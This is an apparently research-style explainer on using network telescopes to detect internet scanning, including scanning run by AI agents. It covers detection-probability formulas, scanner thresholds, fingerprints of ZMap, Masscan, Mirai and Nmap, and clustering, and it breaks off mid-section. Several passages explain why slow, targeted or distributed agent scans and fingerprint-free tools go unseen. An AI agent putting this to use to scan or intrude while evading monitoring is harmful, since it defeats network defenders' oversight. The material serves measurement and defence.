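# Network telescopes as sensors for internet scanning and intrusion by AI agents

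## What a network telescope records and what counts as AI-run scanning

A network telescope is a block of unused internet addresses, together with equipment that records every packet arriving there. Other networks can route traffic to the block, but no computer or service is there to reply. The name comes from astronomy. *Network Telescopes* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2004) compares packets arriving at a block of addresses to photons entering a lens, because a larger block collects more packets just as a wider aperture collects more photons.

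Researchers have used network telescopes for about twenty-five years to follow worms, denial-of-service attacks and botnets (networks of infected machines under one operator's control). The newest possible source of the traffic they record is the AI agent, a language model that chooses actions in a loop and carries them out through software tools. This raises the questions of whether telescope data can be used to distinguish scanning run by AI agents from the ordinary traffic of botnets and scanning tools, and which identifying signals remain once agents change how they scan.

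### Addresses, ports and the first packet

An address in version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4) is a 32-bit number, so there are 2^32 addresses, or about 4.29 billion. Engineers describe a block of addresses by the number of leading bits they share. A /8 fixes the first 8 bits and leaves 24 free, which gives about 16.8 million addresses, or 1/256 of the IPv4 total. A /16 holds 65,536 addresses and a /24 holds 256. IPv6 uses 128-bit addresses, which allows far too many to scan exhaustively, and IPv6 telescopes have so far attracted little traffic unless their operators advertise them.

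A port is a number that directs a packet to one service on the receiving machine. By convention, port 22 is used for SSH, the usual way to log in to a server remotely. Port 23 is used for Telnet, SSH's unencrypted predecessor, and port 445 for Windows file sharing. Scanning means sending packets to many addresses, or to many ports on one address, to learn which respond.

Most of these services run over TCP, which opens every connection with a three-step handshake. The client sends a packet with the SYN flag set, a machine with a service on that port replies with SYN and ACK together, and the client confirms with an ACK. The client normally sends data, such as a web request or a username, only after this handshake. A telescope that never answers therefore receives only the SYN and perhaps a few retries. The SYN packet contains two addresses, two port numbers and some technical header fields,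 but usually no content. UDP, the other common protocol, has no handshake, so even a silent telescope records the data in a sender's first packet.

Any packet that reaches an unused address is unsolicited, because no web address leads there and no machine there requested it. Such packets are not necessarily hostile, since companies and universities routinely scan all of IPv4 to map it. In *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation*, Kempen, Mok and colleagues (2026) put silent sensors on 336 cloud addresses in April 2025 and counted about 5.9 million connection attempts from well-known scanning services such as Shodan and Censys.

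The address block behind the telescope at the University of California San Diego (UCSD) contains pockets that radio amateurs use, and the operators have to filter those out. According to CAIDA's *Curated AI-ready Network telescope datasets for Internet Security (CANIS)*, a project proposal from the research centre that runs the telescope, the filter was out of date by mid-2023. Researchers noticed traffic that should not have been there, and some expected traffic was missing.

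### What arrives, from Code Red to Mirai

The traffic a network telescope receives is called internet background radiation. Most of it is scans. Some is backscatter, which occurs when an attacker floods a victim with packets that carry forged source addresses. The victim replies to those addresses, some of which happen to belong to the telescope. The rest comes from misconfiguration, such as a mistyped address or a wrong device setting.

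Analysts use TCP flags to separate scanning, backscatter and misconfiguration. In *Internet Background Radiation Revisited*, Wustrow, Karir and colleagues counted a SYN alone as scanning, replies (SYN with ACK, ACK alone, or the reset packet RST) as backscatter, and everything else as misconfiguration. On a mostly unused /8 at Merit Network in Michigan, they counted 1.7 billion packets of scanning, 1.0 billion of backscatter and 0.8 billion of misconfiguration in one week of February 2006. In the same week of 2010, there were 15.5 billion packets of scanning, 1.6 billion of backscatter and 5.2 billion of misconfiguration. Scanning had grown from about half of the traffic to 70%.

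Recent figures are even higher. *Split Skies* (Kempen, Schumann and Holz, 2026) classed 98% of the packets at its DigitalOcean addresses as scanning, and 99.3% at Tencent. Part of the rise comes from counting every UDP packet as a scan, whereas the 2010 rule classed UDP as misconfiguration, and from a firewall error that kept all ICMP packets out of the Tencent data. The 2010 rule's use of flags can also undercount scanning. Some scanners probe with reset packets, as CAIDA's *The UCSD Network Telescope* notes, and the rule would count those as backscatter.

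Telescopes became well known for recording worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human help. Many worms pick their next target at random, so a telescope covering a /8 receives roughly one in every 256 of their probes. CAIDA (2001) counted more than 359,000 computers infected by the Code Red worm in under 14 hours on 19 July 2001, with over 2,000 new victims a minute at the peak. Three years later, Pang still found in *Internet Background Radiation* that worms and "autorooters", scripts that break into machines automatically, dominated the probes. The Conficker worm later spread through Windows file sharing, which uses port 445. At Merit, that port's share of TCP packets rose from 7.2% in February 2008 to 70.8% a year later and 83.1% the year after that, according to Wustrow and colleagues.

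In February 2011 a botnet scanned the entire IPv4 space for internet telephony servers, spreading the work over about 3 million addresses to make the scan hard to notice. Mirai, which appeared in 2016, scanned more conspicuously. It took over devices such as home routers and internet cameras and used them for denial-of-service attacks. Feurstein and Betzer's *Overview of Network Telescopes* reports that Merit's telescope received about 1.6 billion packets a day in the seven months from July 2016, the period in which Mirai emerged. Telnet, the service through which Mirai first spread, has remained the top target since. Ismail, Hammad and colleagues (2025), in *Merit Network Telescope*, sampled one hour a week throughout 2024 and found port 23, which Telnet uses, ahead of the other leading ports by a factor of about four.

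Code Red, Conficker and Mirai had to scan to spread, and each machine they infected began scanning too. An AI agent looking for a way into one company doesn't need to spread this way. Much of what telescopes do well depends on this kind of scanning, which agents may not do.

### The main telescopes and their present sizes

Three telescopes supply much of the research data. The figures below come from *Through a Smaller Lens* (Degen, Kempen and colleagues), which compared all three over one week in April 2025.

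| Telescope | Address blocks | Addresses monitored | Packets in one hour, 5 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD | most of a /9 and the adjacent /10 | 10.9 million | 3.55 billion |
| Merit ORION | scattered blocks, from /14 to /23 | 476,000 | 209 million |
| SURF (Netherlands) | one /16 and three /24s | 66,300 | 25 million |

In each case, an unused address receives an average of 325 to 440 unsolicited packets an hour, or five to seven a minute.

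The UCSD telescope began as a full /8, which the amateur radio community had received in 1981. The community's foundation sold a quarter of it to a cloud provider in 2019 and has since leased out or assigned parts of the remainder. Kempen and colleagues put what is left at 63.56% of the original. Degen and colleagues' count is closer to 65%, and small differences are to be expected while assignments keep changing. CAIDA still describes the network on its page as about 1/256 of IPv4, which was true of the full /8, but the monitored part is now closer to 1/394.

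Merit cut its telescope to about 500,000 addresses in 2018, and it now has 96% fewer addresses than it did when researchers compared it with UCSD's a decade ago. SURF, the Dutch research and education network, runs the smallest and newest of the three. A scanner can only skip a telescope whose location is known, and few people know which addresses SURF watches, so its telescope is a useful check on the other two.

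Researchers don't always get to analyse everything a telescope receives. The UCSD telescope takes in 3.86 terabytes a day on average. It keeps raw packets at hand for 30 days before moving them to an archive, and also offers summaries that merge traffic into five-minute intervals and record the destination only to the nearest /16. These summaries are enough to track a botnet, but they omit the order and spacing of individual probes, which a researcher would want when studying how a sender decides where to probe next. Data can also be lost during bursts of traffic. CAIDA recorded 166 surges in 2024 similar to one that overwhelmed the capture system and made it drop packets from unrelated senders. A botnet remains visible despite such losses, but a sender that contributed only three packets may disappear from the data.

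### From silent telescopes to honeypots

The telescopes described so far are passive, meaning they never reply to traffic. This makes them cheap to run over millions of addresses, but they miss the second half of a common scanning method. Feurstein and Betzer explain that many scanners work in two phases. In the first, the scanner sends SYN packets very fast, without keeping track of them, to find out which addresses answer. In the second, it returns to those addresses, opens a normal connection and sends a request. Because a passive telescope never answers, the scanner has no reason to return to it.

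A reactive telescope replies to scanners. Spoki, the best-known example, answers each SYN, waits for the scanner to come back, completes the handshake, stores the first data it receives and then resets the connection. Its developers ran it on four /24 blocks and showed that the software could handle a million packets a second. The first data a scanner sends may be a web request or an attempt to exploit a known flaw, so it often reveals what the sender was after, but not what the sender would have done next.

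A honeypot is a decoy service that, unlike a silent telescope, replies to visitors and so can collect login attempts, commands and copies of malware. Its coverage is limited, because most honeypot software handles one IPv4 address per running copy, according to CAIDA's *Internet Voyager for Gathering Cyber Threat Intelligence*. Honeypots also change the traffic they measure. When the same team added a highly interactive honeypot to an experimental IPv6 telescope, traffic rose more than a hundredfold. A count of visitors at a honeypot therefore cannot substitute for a count at a silent telescope.

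Whether a sensor replies to scans matters more for AI agents than it did for worms. The Code Red worm behaved much the same whatever it met, but a language model chooses its next step based on the reply it receives. A passive telescope never replies, so it probably misses the model's most distinctive behaviour.

### Four things that reports call AI scanning

A language model produces text and does not send packets itself. A program around the model, called a harness, gives it tools and instructions, runs the commands in its text, and returns the results to it. Most of what a telescope could record of this activity comes from whatever program the harness started.

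If the model writes a command for Nmap or Masscan, two widely used scanners, and the harness runs it, the scanner builds its packets exactly as it would if a person had typed the command. The agent makes choices such as which ports to try, when to start and what to do with the results.

An agent can also choose each probe itself, opening one connection, reading the result and then picking the next address. The packets come from the operating system's ordinary networking code and look like any other connection attempt. Each choice requires a call to the model, which typically takes seconds, while Masscan can send many thousands of packets in one second. An agent scanning this way sends so few packets that even a large telescope may well receive none.

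Running AI-written code is different from AI-run scanning. If someone asks a chatbot for a port scanner, saves the script and lets it run for a year, no model takes part in the scanning. The traffic may match no known tool, but that shows only that the code is new, not that AI wrote it, because people have always written their own scanners.

Finally, some scanning looks for AI services that their owners have left open to the internet. For example, Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware, uses port 11434 by default. A jump in packets to that port is good evidence that somebody wants access to other people's models, but an ordinary botnet can produce that traffic without any AI.

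AI-run scanning here means scanning in which an AI agent decides what to probe, when, or with which tool. This includes an agent that launches Masscan and one that picks its own probes. It excludes scripts written by a chatbot, and scans for Ollama servers unless an agent directs them. Real incidents can combine all four. For example, an agent might write a scanner, run it and look for exposed models, which would count as AI-run because the agent makes the decisions. If a person dictates the exact command and the agent only passes it on, the agent has decided nothing, but a telescope could not distinguish this from AI-run scanning because the packets would be the same.

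Attributing traffic can mean identifying the scanning tool, the harness, the model or the human operator that produced it, and identifying one does not by itself identify the others. Packet headers are most useful for identifying the tool, because different scanning programs fill in the fields differently. The telescope's only starting point is the source, meaning the address a packet claims to come from. One operator can use millions of sources, as in the 2011 telephony scan, and many machines can share one source. Some sources are forged. In the week that Degen and colleagues studied, one burst of faked traffic aimed at the UCSD telescope raised the number of apparent sources to 79 times its usual level.

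## How much scanning a telescope of a given size detects

The chance that a telescope receives any packets from a scan depends on the telescope's share of IPv4 addresses and the number of probes the scanner sends. In the standard model, which Moore and colleagues worked out in 2004, the scanner picks each target at random from all IPv4 addresses.

### The chance of at least one hit

Let f be the telescope's share of IPv4. A random probe lands in the telescope with probability f and misses with probability 1 − f. If the scanner picks every target independently, N probes all miss with probability (1 − f)^N. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

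1 − (1 − f)^N

and the expected number of hits is fN.

If a scanner sends 1,000 probes, the UCSD telescope has about a 95% chance of receiving at least one and would receive 2.9 on average, because its /9 and /10 together make up 3/1024 of IPv4, or about 0.29%. Degen and colleagues counted only 10.9 million addresses as monitored, or 0.254% of IPv4, which lowers the chance to 92%. Merit's telescope, with about 475,000 addresses, has a 10% chance of receiving at least one of the 1,000 probes. The 336 silent cloud sensors that Kempen and colleagues ran have a chance below one in 10,000. A scanner would have to send about 38 million probes to have a 95% chance of reaching one of those sensors.

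The formula also holds for IPv6, but f is tiny. A scanner sending 100,000 random probes a second across all of IPv6 would take 89 years on average to hit a /48, a common allocation for a single site. *A Detailed Measurement View on IPv6 Scanners and Their Adaption to BGP* (2025) finds that IPv6 scanners respond instead to triggers such as newly announced address blocks. The calculations below are for IPv4.

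### The time to detection

A scanner that sends r probes a second has sent rT of them after T seconds. Putting rT in place of N and solving for T gives the time needed to reach a detection probability P:

T = ln(1 − P) / (r × ln(1 − f))

The average wait for the first hit is 1/(rf). Reaching 95% takes about three times as long, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3.

Moore and colleagues considered a machine that sends 10 random probes a second, roughly the pace of Code Red. A /8 telescope receives its first packet from that machine after 25.6 seconds on average, but the waits vary so much that a scan lasting 25.6 seconds has a 37% chance of going undetected. The chance of detection reaches 95% after 1.3 minutes on a /8, 5.5 hours on a /16 and 58 days on a /24. With a single address, the first packet would take on average more than 13 years to arrive.

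The table applies the formula to current telescopes at three scanning speeds. One probe every five seconds is a plausible pace for an AI agent that chooses each target itself, and Masscan can send 100,000 a second on a fast connection.

| Sensors | Probes for a 95% chance of a hit | Time at one probe per 5 seconds | Time at 10 per second | Time at 100,000 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD, 10.9 million addresses | 1,180 | 1.6 hours | 2 minutes | 0.01 seconds |
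| Merit, 476,000 | 27,000 | 1.6 days | 45 minutes | 0.3 seconds |
| SURF, 66,300 | 194,000 | 11 days | 5.4 hours | 2 seconds |
| Cloud sensors, 336 | 38 million | 6 years | 44 days | 6.4 minutes |

An agent that launches Masscan against all of IPv4 will appear in the data of any of the three large telescopes almost immediately. An agent that picks its own random targets has to keep scanning for an hour and a half before the UCSD telescope is likely to receive a packet from it. If it stops after 100 addresses, the chance that a telescope receives a packet is 22% at UCSD and 1% at Merit.

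One packet is rarely enough to work with, since a mistyped address can produce one too. The chance of at least k hits out of N probes comes from the binomial distribution:

1 − Σ C(N, y) × f^y × (1 − f)^(N − y), summed over y from 0 to k − 1

Here C(N, y) is the number of ways to choose y probes out of N. Moore and colleagues applied the formula to a denial-of-service victim that sends 500 reply packets a second for one minute, or 30,000 in all. A /8 telescope has a 95% chance of receiving at least 100 of them, while a /16 has a 37% chance of receiving at least one. A scanner must send about 1,180 probes for the UCSD telescope to have a 95% chance of receiving at least one, and about 13,300 for it to have the same chance of receiving at least 25.

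Under the same model, if n packets arrive, the best estimate of the total sent is n/f, with a typical relative error of about 1/√n. The error is about 10% with 100 packets and 50% with four, so four packets show little more than that a scan took place. Durumeric, Bailey and Halderman (2014), in *An Internet-Wide View of Internet-Wide Scanning*, extrapolated this way from 5.5 million dark addresses at Merit. They estimated that one machine run by Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans for insecure servers, sent 97 billion probes in January 2014.

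Slow scans are also often split into several events in the data, because analysts treat a source's next packet as a new scan once it has been silent for a set time. Moore and colleagues calculated that a five-minute limit on a /16 telescope would tend to split a week-long event at any rate between about 0.1 and 2,150 packets a second. *Aggressive Internet-Wide Scanners* (Anand, Dainotti and colleagues, 2023) used a limit of around ten minutes for Merit's telescope, derived from the telescope's size and an assumed two-day scan at 100 packets a second. An agent sending one random probe every five seconds would hit that telescope about once in 12.5 hours, so nearly every hit would be recorded as a separate event.

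### When a source counts as a scanner

Under the most common rule, a source counts as a scanner if it contacts 25 different addresses on the same port within five minutes. This is the default in Zeek, formerly called Bro, a program that monitors network traffic for intrusions. CAIDA's *Telescope Darknet Scanners Dataset* applies the rule unchanged to the UCSD telescope.

Zeek's rule comes from live networks, where it has to separate scanners from ordinary users who contact several machines in a few minutes. *Zooming Into the Darknet* (2021) calls such thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and argues that a telescope doesn't need one, because ordinary users send nothing to dark addresses. But misconfigured devices and victims of forged traffic do send packets there, so most studies keep some threshold. With a threshold of two addresses, Kempen and colleagues counted over 1.2 million sources at UCSD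 that were scanning across hosts. The count fell to 47,010 with a threshold of 25 addresses and to 1,098 with a threshold of 50. Some of the sources that dropped out moved to other categories, such as scanners that try many ports on a few hosts.

Requiring a fixed number of hits in a fixed time sets a minimum speed for the scanners a telescope can reliably detect, and the minimum is higher for smaller telescopes. To average 25 hits in five minutes, a random scanner has to send 25/(300f) probes a second, where f is the fraction of IPv4 addresses the telescope monitors. This is 33 a second at UCSD, about 750 at Merit, 5,400 at SURF and over a million for the 336 cloud addresses. A telescope that shrinks will therefore record fewer scanners even if nobody changes how they scan. Ismail and colleagues raise the need to normalise Merit's long record for this reason, since its telescope lost most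 of its addresses in 2018.

Kempen and colleagues give the example of a scanner sending 100,000 packets a second. In 15 minutes it sends 90 million packets, of which about 226,430 should reach the UCSD telescope and about seven the cloud sensors. If a source had to contact 25 addresses to count as a scanner, the cloud sensors would miss this one, even though it is among the faster scanners on the internet. They therefore tried a range of thresholds on each telescope and chose the point beyond which a stricter threshold removed few further sources. The resulting thresholds were 25 addresses in 15 minutes for UCSD, 15 for SURF and 10 for the cloud. As a check, they compared the results with FireHOL, a public collection of addresses reported for abuse. Lowering the cloud sensors' threshold from 25 to 10 increased the number of FireHOL addresses in their list of scanners from 2,670 to 3,626.

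The adjusted thresholds are an improvement, but they don't make the telescopes equally sensitive. For a random scanner, 25 hits in 15 minutes at UCSD corresponds to about 11 probes a second, whereas 10 hits on the cloud sensors corresponds to about 142,000. No threshold on the cloud sensors could match UCSD's sensitivity, because scaling 25 down in proportion to their 336 addresses gives less than a thousandth of a packet.

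Other studies state their minimum scan speed. Durumeric and colleagues required a scan to reach 100 dark addresses at an estimated internet-wide rate of at least 10 packets a second. A random scanner at that rate had a 99% chance of reaching their telescope within 311 seconds. *Have you SYN me?* (Griffioen, Koursiounis and colleagues, 2024) used a telescope of about 71,500 addresses. It kept the requirement of 100 hits, raised the minimum rate to 100 packets a second and treated a scan as over after an hour without packets. By this standard, a source has to probe about 0.15% of IPv4, or roughly 6 million addresses, before it counts as a scanner.

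A threshold can also be a proportion, which applies to a telescope of any size without adjustment. Anand and colleagues called a source aggressive if it reached at least 10% of Merit's dark addresses in one scan. Between January and mid-October 2022, 155,010 of the 57.3 million sources at Merit (0.3%) met this threshold, and they sent 65% of the packets. The rule suits the study's purpose of measuring the load that scanning puts on networks, but an agent that probes one random address every five seconds would need about 70 years to meet it.

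All of these rules remove slow agents from the data, even when some of their packets reach the telescope. A study of AI-run scanning that starts from an existing list of scanners therefore excludes any agent that chooses its own probes one at a time and keeps mainly the agents that launch fast tools.

### From sources to machines and operators

Moore and colleagues showed that the number of packets a telescope receives depends only on the number of scanning machines multiplied by the rate of each, so a packet count alone is not enough to work out how many machines are scanning. A thousand machines sending 10 probes a second each produce the same volume as 10,000 machines sending one. To separate the number of machines from their rate, researchers count distinct sources and then correct for the machines whose probes all missed the telescope.

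If each machine sends N random probes in an hour, a telescope covering a fraction f of the address space is expected to record a share 1 − (1 − f)^N of the machines. Dividing the number of sources it records by that share gives an estimate of the total. Moore and colleagues calculated that in an hour a /16 would record less than 43% of the machines infected with Code Red, and a /14 would record 89%.

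If 1,000 AI agents, each with its own address, sent one probe to a random address every five seconds (720 an hour each), Merit's telescope would record about 77 of the agents in an hour. A researcher who knew the probe rate could estimate from those 77 that there were 1,000 agents, but assuming half the true rate would give an estimate of nearly 2,000.

*A Probabilistic Population Study of the Conficker-C Botnet* (Weaver, 2010) used a model of this kind to estimate how many infected machines were active each hour. *Hierarchical Models for Indirect Observation in Botnet Population Estimation* (Weaver, 2010) points out that worms suit the method because every infected machine runs the same malicious code. One description of how a single machine scans can therefore apply to all of them. AI agents have no common scanning rate, because the pace depends on the model, the harness, the task and the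 tool the agent picks. A researcher would have to learn the mix of rates from a source other than the telescope.

Scaling up the source count by the telescope's size, instead of using the model, gives very inaccurate estimates. At Merit, Degen and colleagues found a median of 28.5 sources an hour per address in a /24, and 1.2 per address in a /16. The larger block has 256 times as many addresses but recorded only about 11 times as many sources, because fast scanners hit both blocks and each source counts only once. The count also grows more slowly than observation time. Over a week, the telescopes recorded 10 to 15 times as many source networks as in five minutes, although a week contains about 2,000 five-minute periods.

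Even a perfect count of sources would count addresses rather than machines. Internet providers often assign a customer a new address after a fixed time, so one infected machine can appear as many sources. In a simplified example from TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at NDSS 2023*, a provider changes addresses every 24 hours, so seven addresses seen over seven days are probably one bot. The paper it announces, *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses* (Böck, Levin and colleagues, 2023), corrects botnet counts using data on how long providers keep addresses unchanged. Uncorrected counts can be drastic overestimates. *The Heisenbot Uncertainty Problem* describes the same problem with the Storm botnet, where the obvious way of counting could give a size many times too large.

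Shared addresses have the opposite effect on the count. Cloudflare (2025) describes how internet providers put many customers behind one address to cope with the shortage of IPv4 addresses, a practice called carrier-grade NAT. VPNs and proxies also send many users' traffic from one address. If a company ran hundreds of agents through one gateway, a telescope would record them as a single busy source. Their combined traffic may exceed a scanner threshold that none of the agents would have reached alone.

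One operator or one agent can also scan from many addresses. The 2011 telephony scan took about 12 days to cover IPv4. Dainotti, King and Claffy (2012) report in *Analysis of Internet-wide Probing using Darknets* that they found it only by chance while studying something else. If its 3 million sources shared the work equally and probed each address once, each sent about 1,430 probes, and fewer than six of those reached the /8 telescope, so no source would have come near 25 hits in five minutes. Splitting a scan has since become routine. ZMap, a fast scanner originally written for researchers, has a built-in option to divide a job among machines. Griffioen and colleagues found 25,809 hosts running ZMap scans in 2023 and 41,038 in 2024, while the number of packets from those scans fell.

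For these reasons, a group can account for a large share of sources but a small share of packets, or the reverse. Griffioen and colleagues traced 55% of scanning sources to home connections, which sent 23% of the packets. Organisations that openly scan the internet made up 0.16% of the sources and sent 33% of the packets. Figures for AI-run scanning therefore need a stated unit (packets, sources, scans or operators) to be comparable. Any errors in deciding which traffic is AI-run are a separate problem.

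### Random choice of targets

All the calculations above assume that a scanner is equally likely to probe any IPv4 address next. Much of the traffic fits this assumption. Degen and colleagues took one /16 from each of the three large telescopes and found that about 37% of the sources appeared in all three within the same hour. A random scanner would have a 95% chance of doing so at about 74 probes a second, which is slow for a scanning tool.

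The model fits less well when a scanner targets some addresses more than others. According to CAIDA, Conficker scanned its own local network and the neighbourhoods of machines it had already infected, as well as random addresses, and the telescope recorded only the random scanning. Moore and colleagues add that a scanner may skip regions of the address space, favour some over others, or use a faulty random number generator. Each of these changes the telescope's effective size, which can seldom be worked out from the packets alone. For example, a machine that scans half of IPv4, including the telescope, at 50 probes a second produces the same traffic at the telescope as one that scans all of IPv4 at 100.

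The chance of detection also depends on whether the scanner picks each address independently. If it instead tries 1,000 consecutive addresses from a random starting point, the expected number of hits at UCSD is still about 2.5, but the whole run usually falls either inside the telescope or outside it. It falls inside only about one time in 400, so the chance of detection drops from 92% to roughly 0.25%.

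The cloud sensors give some idea of how often the assumption of random scanning fails. Kempen and colleagues counted 17,590 sources that each reached at least 10 of the 336 sensor addresses within 15 minutes. A source scanning at random would need to send around 142,000 probes a second to do that, and Griffioen and colleagues found very few scanners that exceed 100,000. So most of the 17,590 sources were probably concentrating on cloud providers' address ranges.

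*Scanning the Scanners* (Richter and Berger, 2019) concludes that telescopes detect only scans of all IPv4, scans of a large enough random subset, and the unlikely scan aimed at the telescope itself. An AI agent told to break into one company, or working from a commercial scanning service's list of live hosts, does none of these. Its chance of choosing an unused address is close to zero, and if it is zero, the telescope will detect nothing however many probes the agent sends.

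## What packets and scan patterns reveal about the scanner

The scan traffic that reaches a telescope is mostly SYN packets with no content, so analysts can learn about the scanner only from the packets' header fields and from patterns across many packets.

### The fields of a SYN packet

Besides the two addresses, the IP header contains a 16-bit identification number (the IP ID) and a time-to-live value (TTL). The IP ID helps a receiver reassemble a packet that a router split. The TTL limits how far a packet can travel. The sender's operating system sets the starting value, and each router subtracts one. Linux starts at 64 and Windows at 128, so a packet that arrives with a TTL of 52 probably came from a Linux machine twelve routers away. Besides the ports and flags, the TCP header contains a 32-bit sequence number, a window size (how much data the sender will accept) and optional settings.

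In an ordinary connection, the operating system fills in all of these fields. Fast scanners bypass it and build the packets themselves, without keeping a list of the addresses they have probed. They can still tell real replies from stray packets because a server's TCP reply includes the sequence number it received, plus one. A scanner that calculates the sequence number from the destination address can repeat the calculation when a reply arrives and check that the reply contains the expected number.

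A stateless scanner has to calculate some packet fields with a formula, but the formula can include a secret key, which makes the result look random to everyone else. ZMap calculates its sequence numbers this way, so analysts had to recognise it by another field. *A High-Throughput FPGA Architecture for Real-Time TCP-SYN Scan Detection* (2026) therefore goes too far when it calls the patterns left by such formulas "an unavoidable artifact of stateless scanning".

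### The marks of individual tools

The table lists the best-known fingerprints. In it, ⊕ means XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where the bits differ.

| Program | Fingerprint |
|---|---|
| Mirai | Sequence number = destination address |
| ZMap before version 4.1.0 | IP ID = 54321 |
| Masscan | IP ID = last 16 bits of destination address ⊕ destination port ⊕ last 16 bits of sequence number |
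| Nmap | For two packets from one run, the XOR of the sequence numbers has identical upper and lower halves |
| Unicornscan | For two packets from one run, the XOR of the sequence numbers equals the XOR of their addresses and ports |

For example, suppose Masscan probes port 80 at 192.0.2.10, an address whose last 16 bits are 522. If the last 16 bits of the sequence number are 40,000, the IP ID will be 522 ⊕ 80 ⊕ 40,000 = 40,474. Nmap and Unicornscan, an older scanner, mask their sequence numbers with a random value that stays the same throughout a run. XORing the sequence numbers of two packets cancels the mask, so an analyst needs at least two packets from the same source.

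*Remote Identification of Port Scan Toolchains* (Ghiëtte, Blenn and Doerr, 2016) tested this kind of identification on traffic to two /16 networks. A random packet matches a 16-bit mark such as ZMap's by chance one time in 65,536, which would produce about 54,000 false matches an hour at the UCSD telescope. Mirai's 32-bit mark would produce about one. Checking several packets from each source removes nearly all of these errors. *Identifying and characterizing ZMap scans* (2019) counted a scan as ZMap's only if at least 95% of its packets had the mark.

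In *The Good, the Bad, and the Scanned*, Koursiounis (2024) looked for these marks in two months of telescope data, with about 10 billion packets per month. ZMap's mark appeared in around 40% of the traffic and Masscan's in less than 0.07%. Mirai's appeared in only 1 to 1.5% of the traffic, but 48% of all sources in June 2023 sent at least one packet with it.

A mark in a packet identifies the code that sent it, but different operators can run the same code. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) reports that Palo Alto Networks uses ZMap for a commercial product that maps companies' exposed systems, and that variants of the Mirai and Medusa botnets adopted ZMap between 2021 and 2023. If an AI agent ran ZMap, its packets would carry the same mark as packets from the company or the botnets.

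### How ZMap dropped its fixed identifier

In the first quarter of 2024, 35.4% of TCP scan packets at Merit's telescope had ZMap's fixed IP ID. The share was 69% on port 80, used for websites, and 12% on Telnet's port 23. ZMap didn't use the fixed value to check replies, since a reply doesn't repeat the IP ID. Durumeric and colleagues, who develop ZMap, scanned a tenth of IPv4 three times with fixed and random values and found no significant difference in the number of replies.

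ZMap's developers removed the fixed IP ID anyway. For version 4.1.0, ZMap's *Releases* lists the change "Randomize the IP packet ID to prevent fingerprinting of scan traffic". The same version removed another mark by making Windows-style TCP options the default, because more ordinary-looking packets get more replies. Early versions sent no options, which made their packets unusual, and found 1.5 to 2% fewer services on port 80 as a result.

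ZMap's stable release has since reached version 4.4.0, but researchers' labels still depend on the old value. Gao, Mok and colleagues note that the ZMap label in *DarkBench*, their CAIDA project for comparing detection methods, works only up to version 4.1.0. One of their three datasets is from April 2025, so it almost certainly includes ZMap traffic that the label misses. Merit's records also have a field for ZMap, alongside Masscan and Mirai, according to *Analyzing Unsolicited Internet Traffic* (2026).

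A falling share of marked packets since 2024 may therefore mean only that people updated ZMap. This complicates comparisons across the change, such as the one between 2021 and 2025 in *Characterizing AI-Assisted Bot Traffic in Darknet Data* (Carbajal, Faultersack and colleagues, 2026). An AI-written scanner would show up as traffic from an unknown tool, as updated copies of ZMap now do.

### Ports, address order and coordination

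The order in which ZMap visits addresses can still identify it. To cover IPv4 in a scrambled order without repeats, ZMap originally started from some number and repeatedly multiplied by a fixed value g, each time taking the remainder after division by the prime p = 2^32 + 15. With p = 7 and g = 3, for example, the sequence from 1 is 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1, which includes every number from 1 to 6 once. The order looks random, but g and the starting point determine it.

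*Identifying and characterizing ZMap scans* reconstructed ZMap's underlying sequence from the addresses scanned. In the paper's telescope data, this worked for 37.8% of the TCP scans marked with ZMap's fixed IP ID and 7.5% of the marked UDP scans. Traffic from a backbone link also contained three scans that followed ZMap's order but lacked the fixed IP ID, so some users were removing the mark years before the developers did. Newer versions of ZMap draw the address and port together from a larger sequence, so the method would need adapting.

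Analysts also look at how a source spreads its packets over ports. A common measure is entropy:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of the source's packets that go to port i. A source that only probes port 23 has an entropy of 0 bits. One that sends nine packets in ten to port 23 and the rest to port 2323 has 0.47 bits, and one that spreads its packets evenly over all 65,536 ports has 16. The same formula works for destination addresses.

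Entropy ignores order, so a scanner that tries ports 1 to 1,000 in sequence gets the same value as one that shuffles them. It also depends on the number of packets received. Ten packets can't produce more than log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, however widely the source is scanning. Neither a high nor a low value would indicate an AI agent. An agent that tries three likely ports has low entropy, as Mirai does, and one that launches a scan of all ports has high entropy, as any other scanner doing so would.

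Header patterns can also link machines that split a scan between them, because these machines usually run the same software. *Discovering Collaboration* finds such groups by the features their headers share. This could expose a set of agents that share an unusual scanner, but agents using an off-the-shelf tool would be harder to separate from its other users.

### Clustering sources and detecting change

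A fingerprint can identify only a tool that someone has already studied. Clustering instead groups sources that behave alike, whatever software they run. *Detecting and Interpreting Changes in Scanning Behavior in Large Network Telescopes* (Kallitsis, Prajapati and colleagues, 2022) presents a clustering system built for Merit's telescope.

The system first drops every source that sent fewer than 50 packets that day, partly because averages over fewer packets are unreliable. On 20 February 2022, this left 223,909 of about 845,000 sources. The telescope then covered a /13, so a scanner choosing addresses at random had to send about 410,000 probes a day, or nearly five a second, to be kept. An agent sending one such probe every five seconds would have sent the telescope about two packets that day.

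The system compiles a profile of each remaining source. The profile includes the number of packets and bytes, the average gap between packets, the number of ports and addresses probed, the TTL values, and whether the packets have TCP options. It also records whether the IP ID and destination address stay constant, rise in fixed steps or look random. A yes-or-no entry for each of 500 popular ports makes the profile so long that the distance between two profiles is a poor guide to their similarity.

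A neural network called an autoencoder therefore compresses each profile x into 50 numbers. One half of the network, f, produces the 50 numbers, and the other half, g, tries to rebuild the profile from them. Training minimises the total error

Σ ‖g(f(x_i)) − x_i‖²

plus a penalty on large weights in the network. On artificial data with known groups, clustering the compressed profiles scored 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. Principal component analysis, a much simpler linear method, scored 0.90, so the neural network added little at this size. With only 10 numbers per source, the scores were 0.87 and 0.56.

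K-means then sorts the sources into 200 clusters. It places 200 centres among the compressed profiles, assigns each source to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

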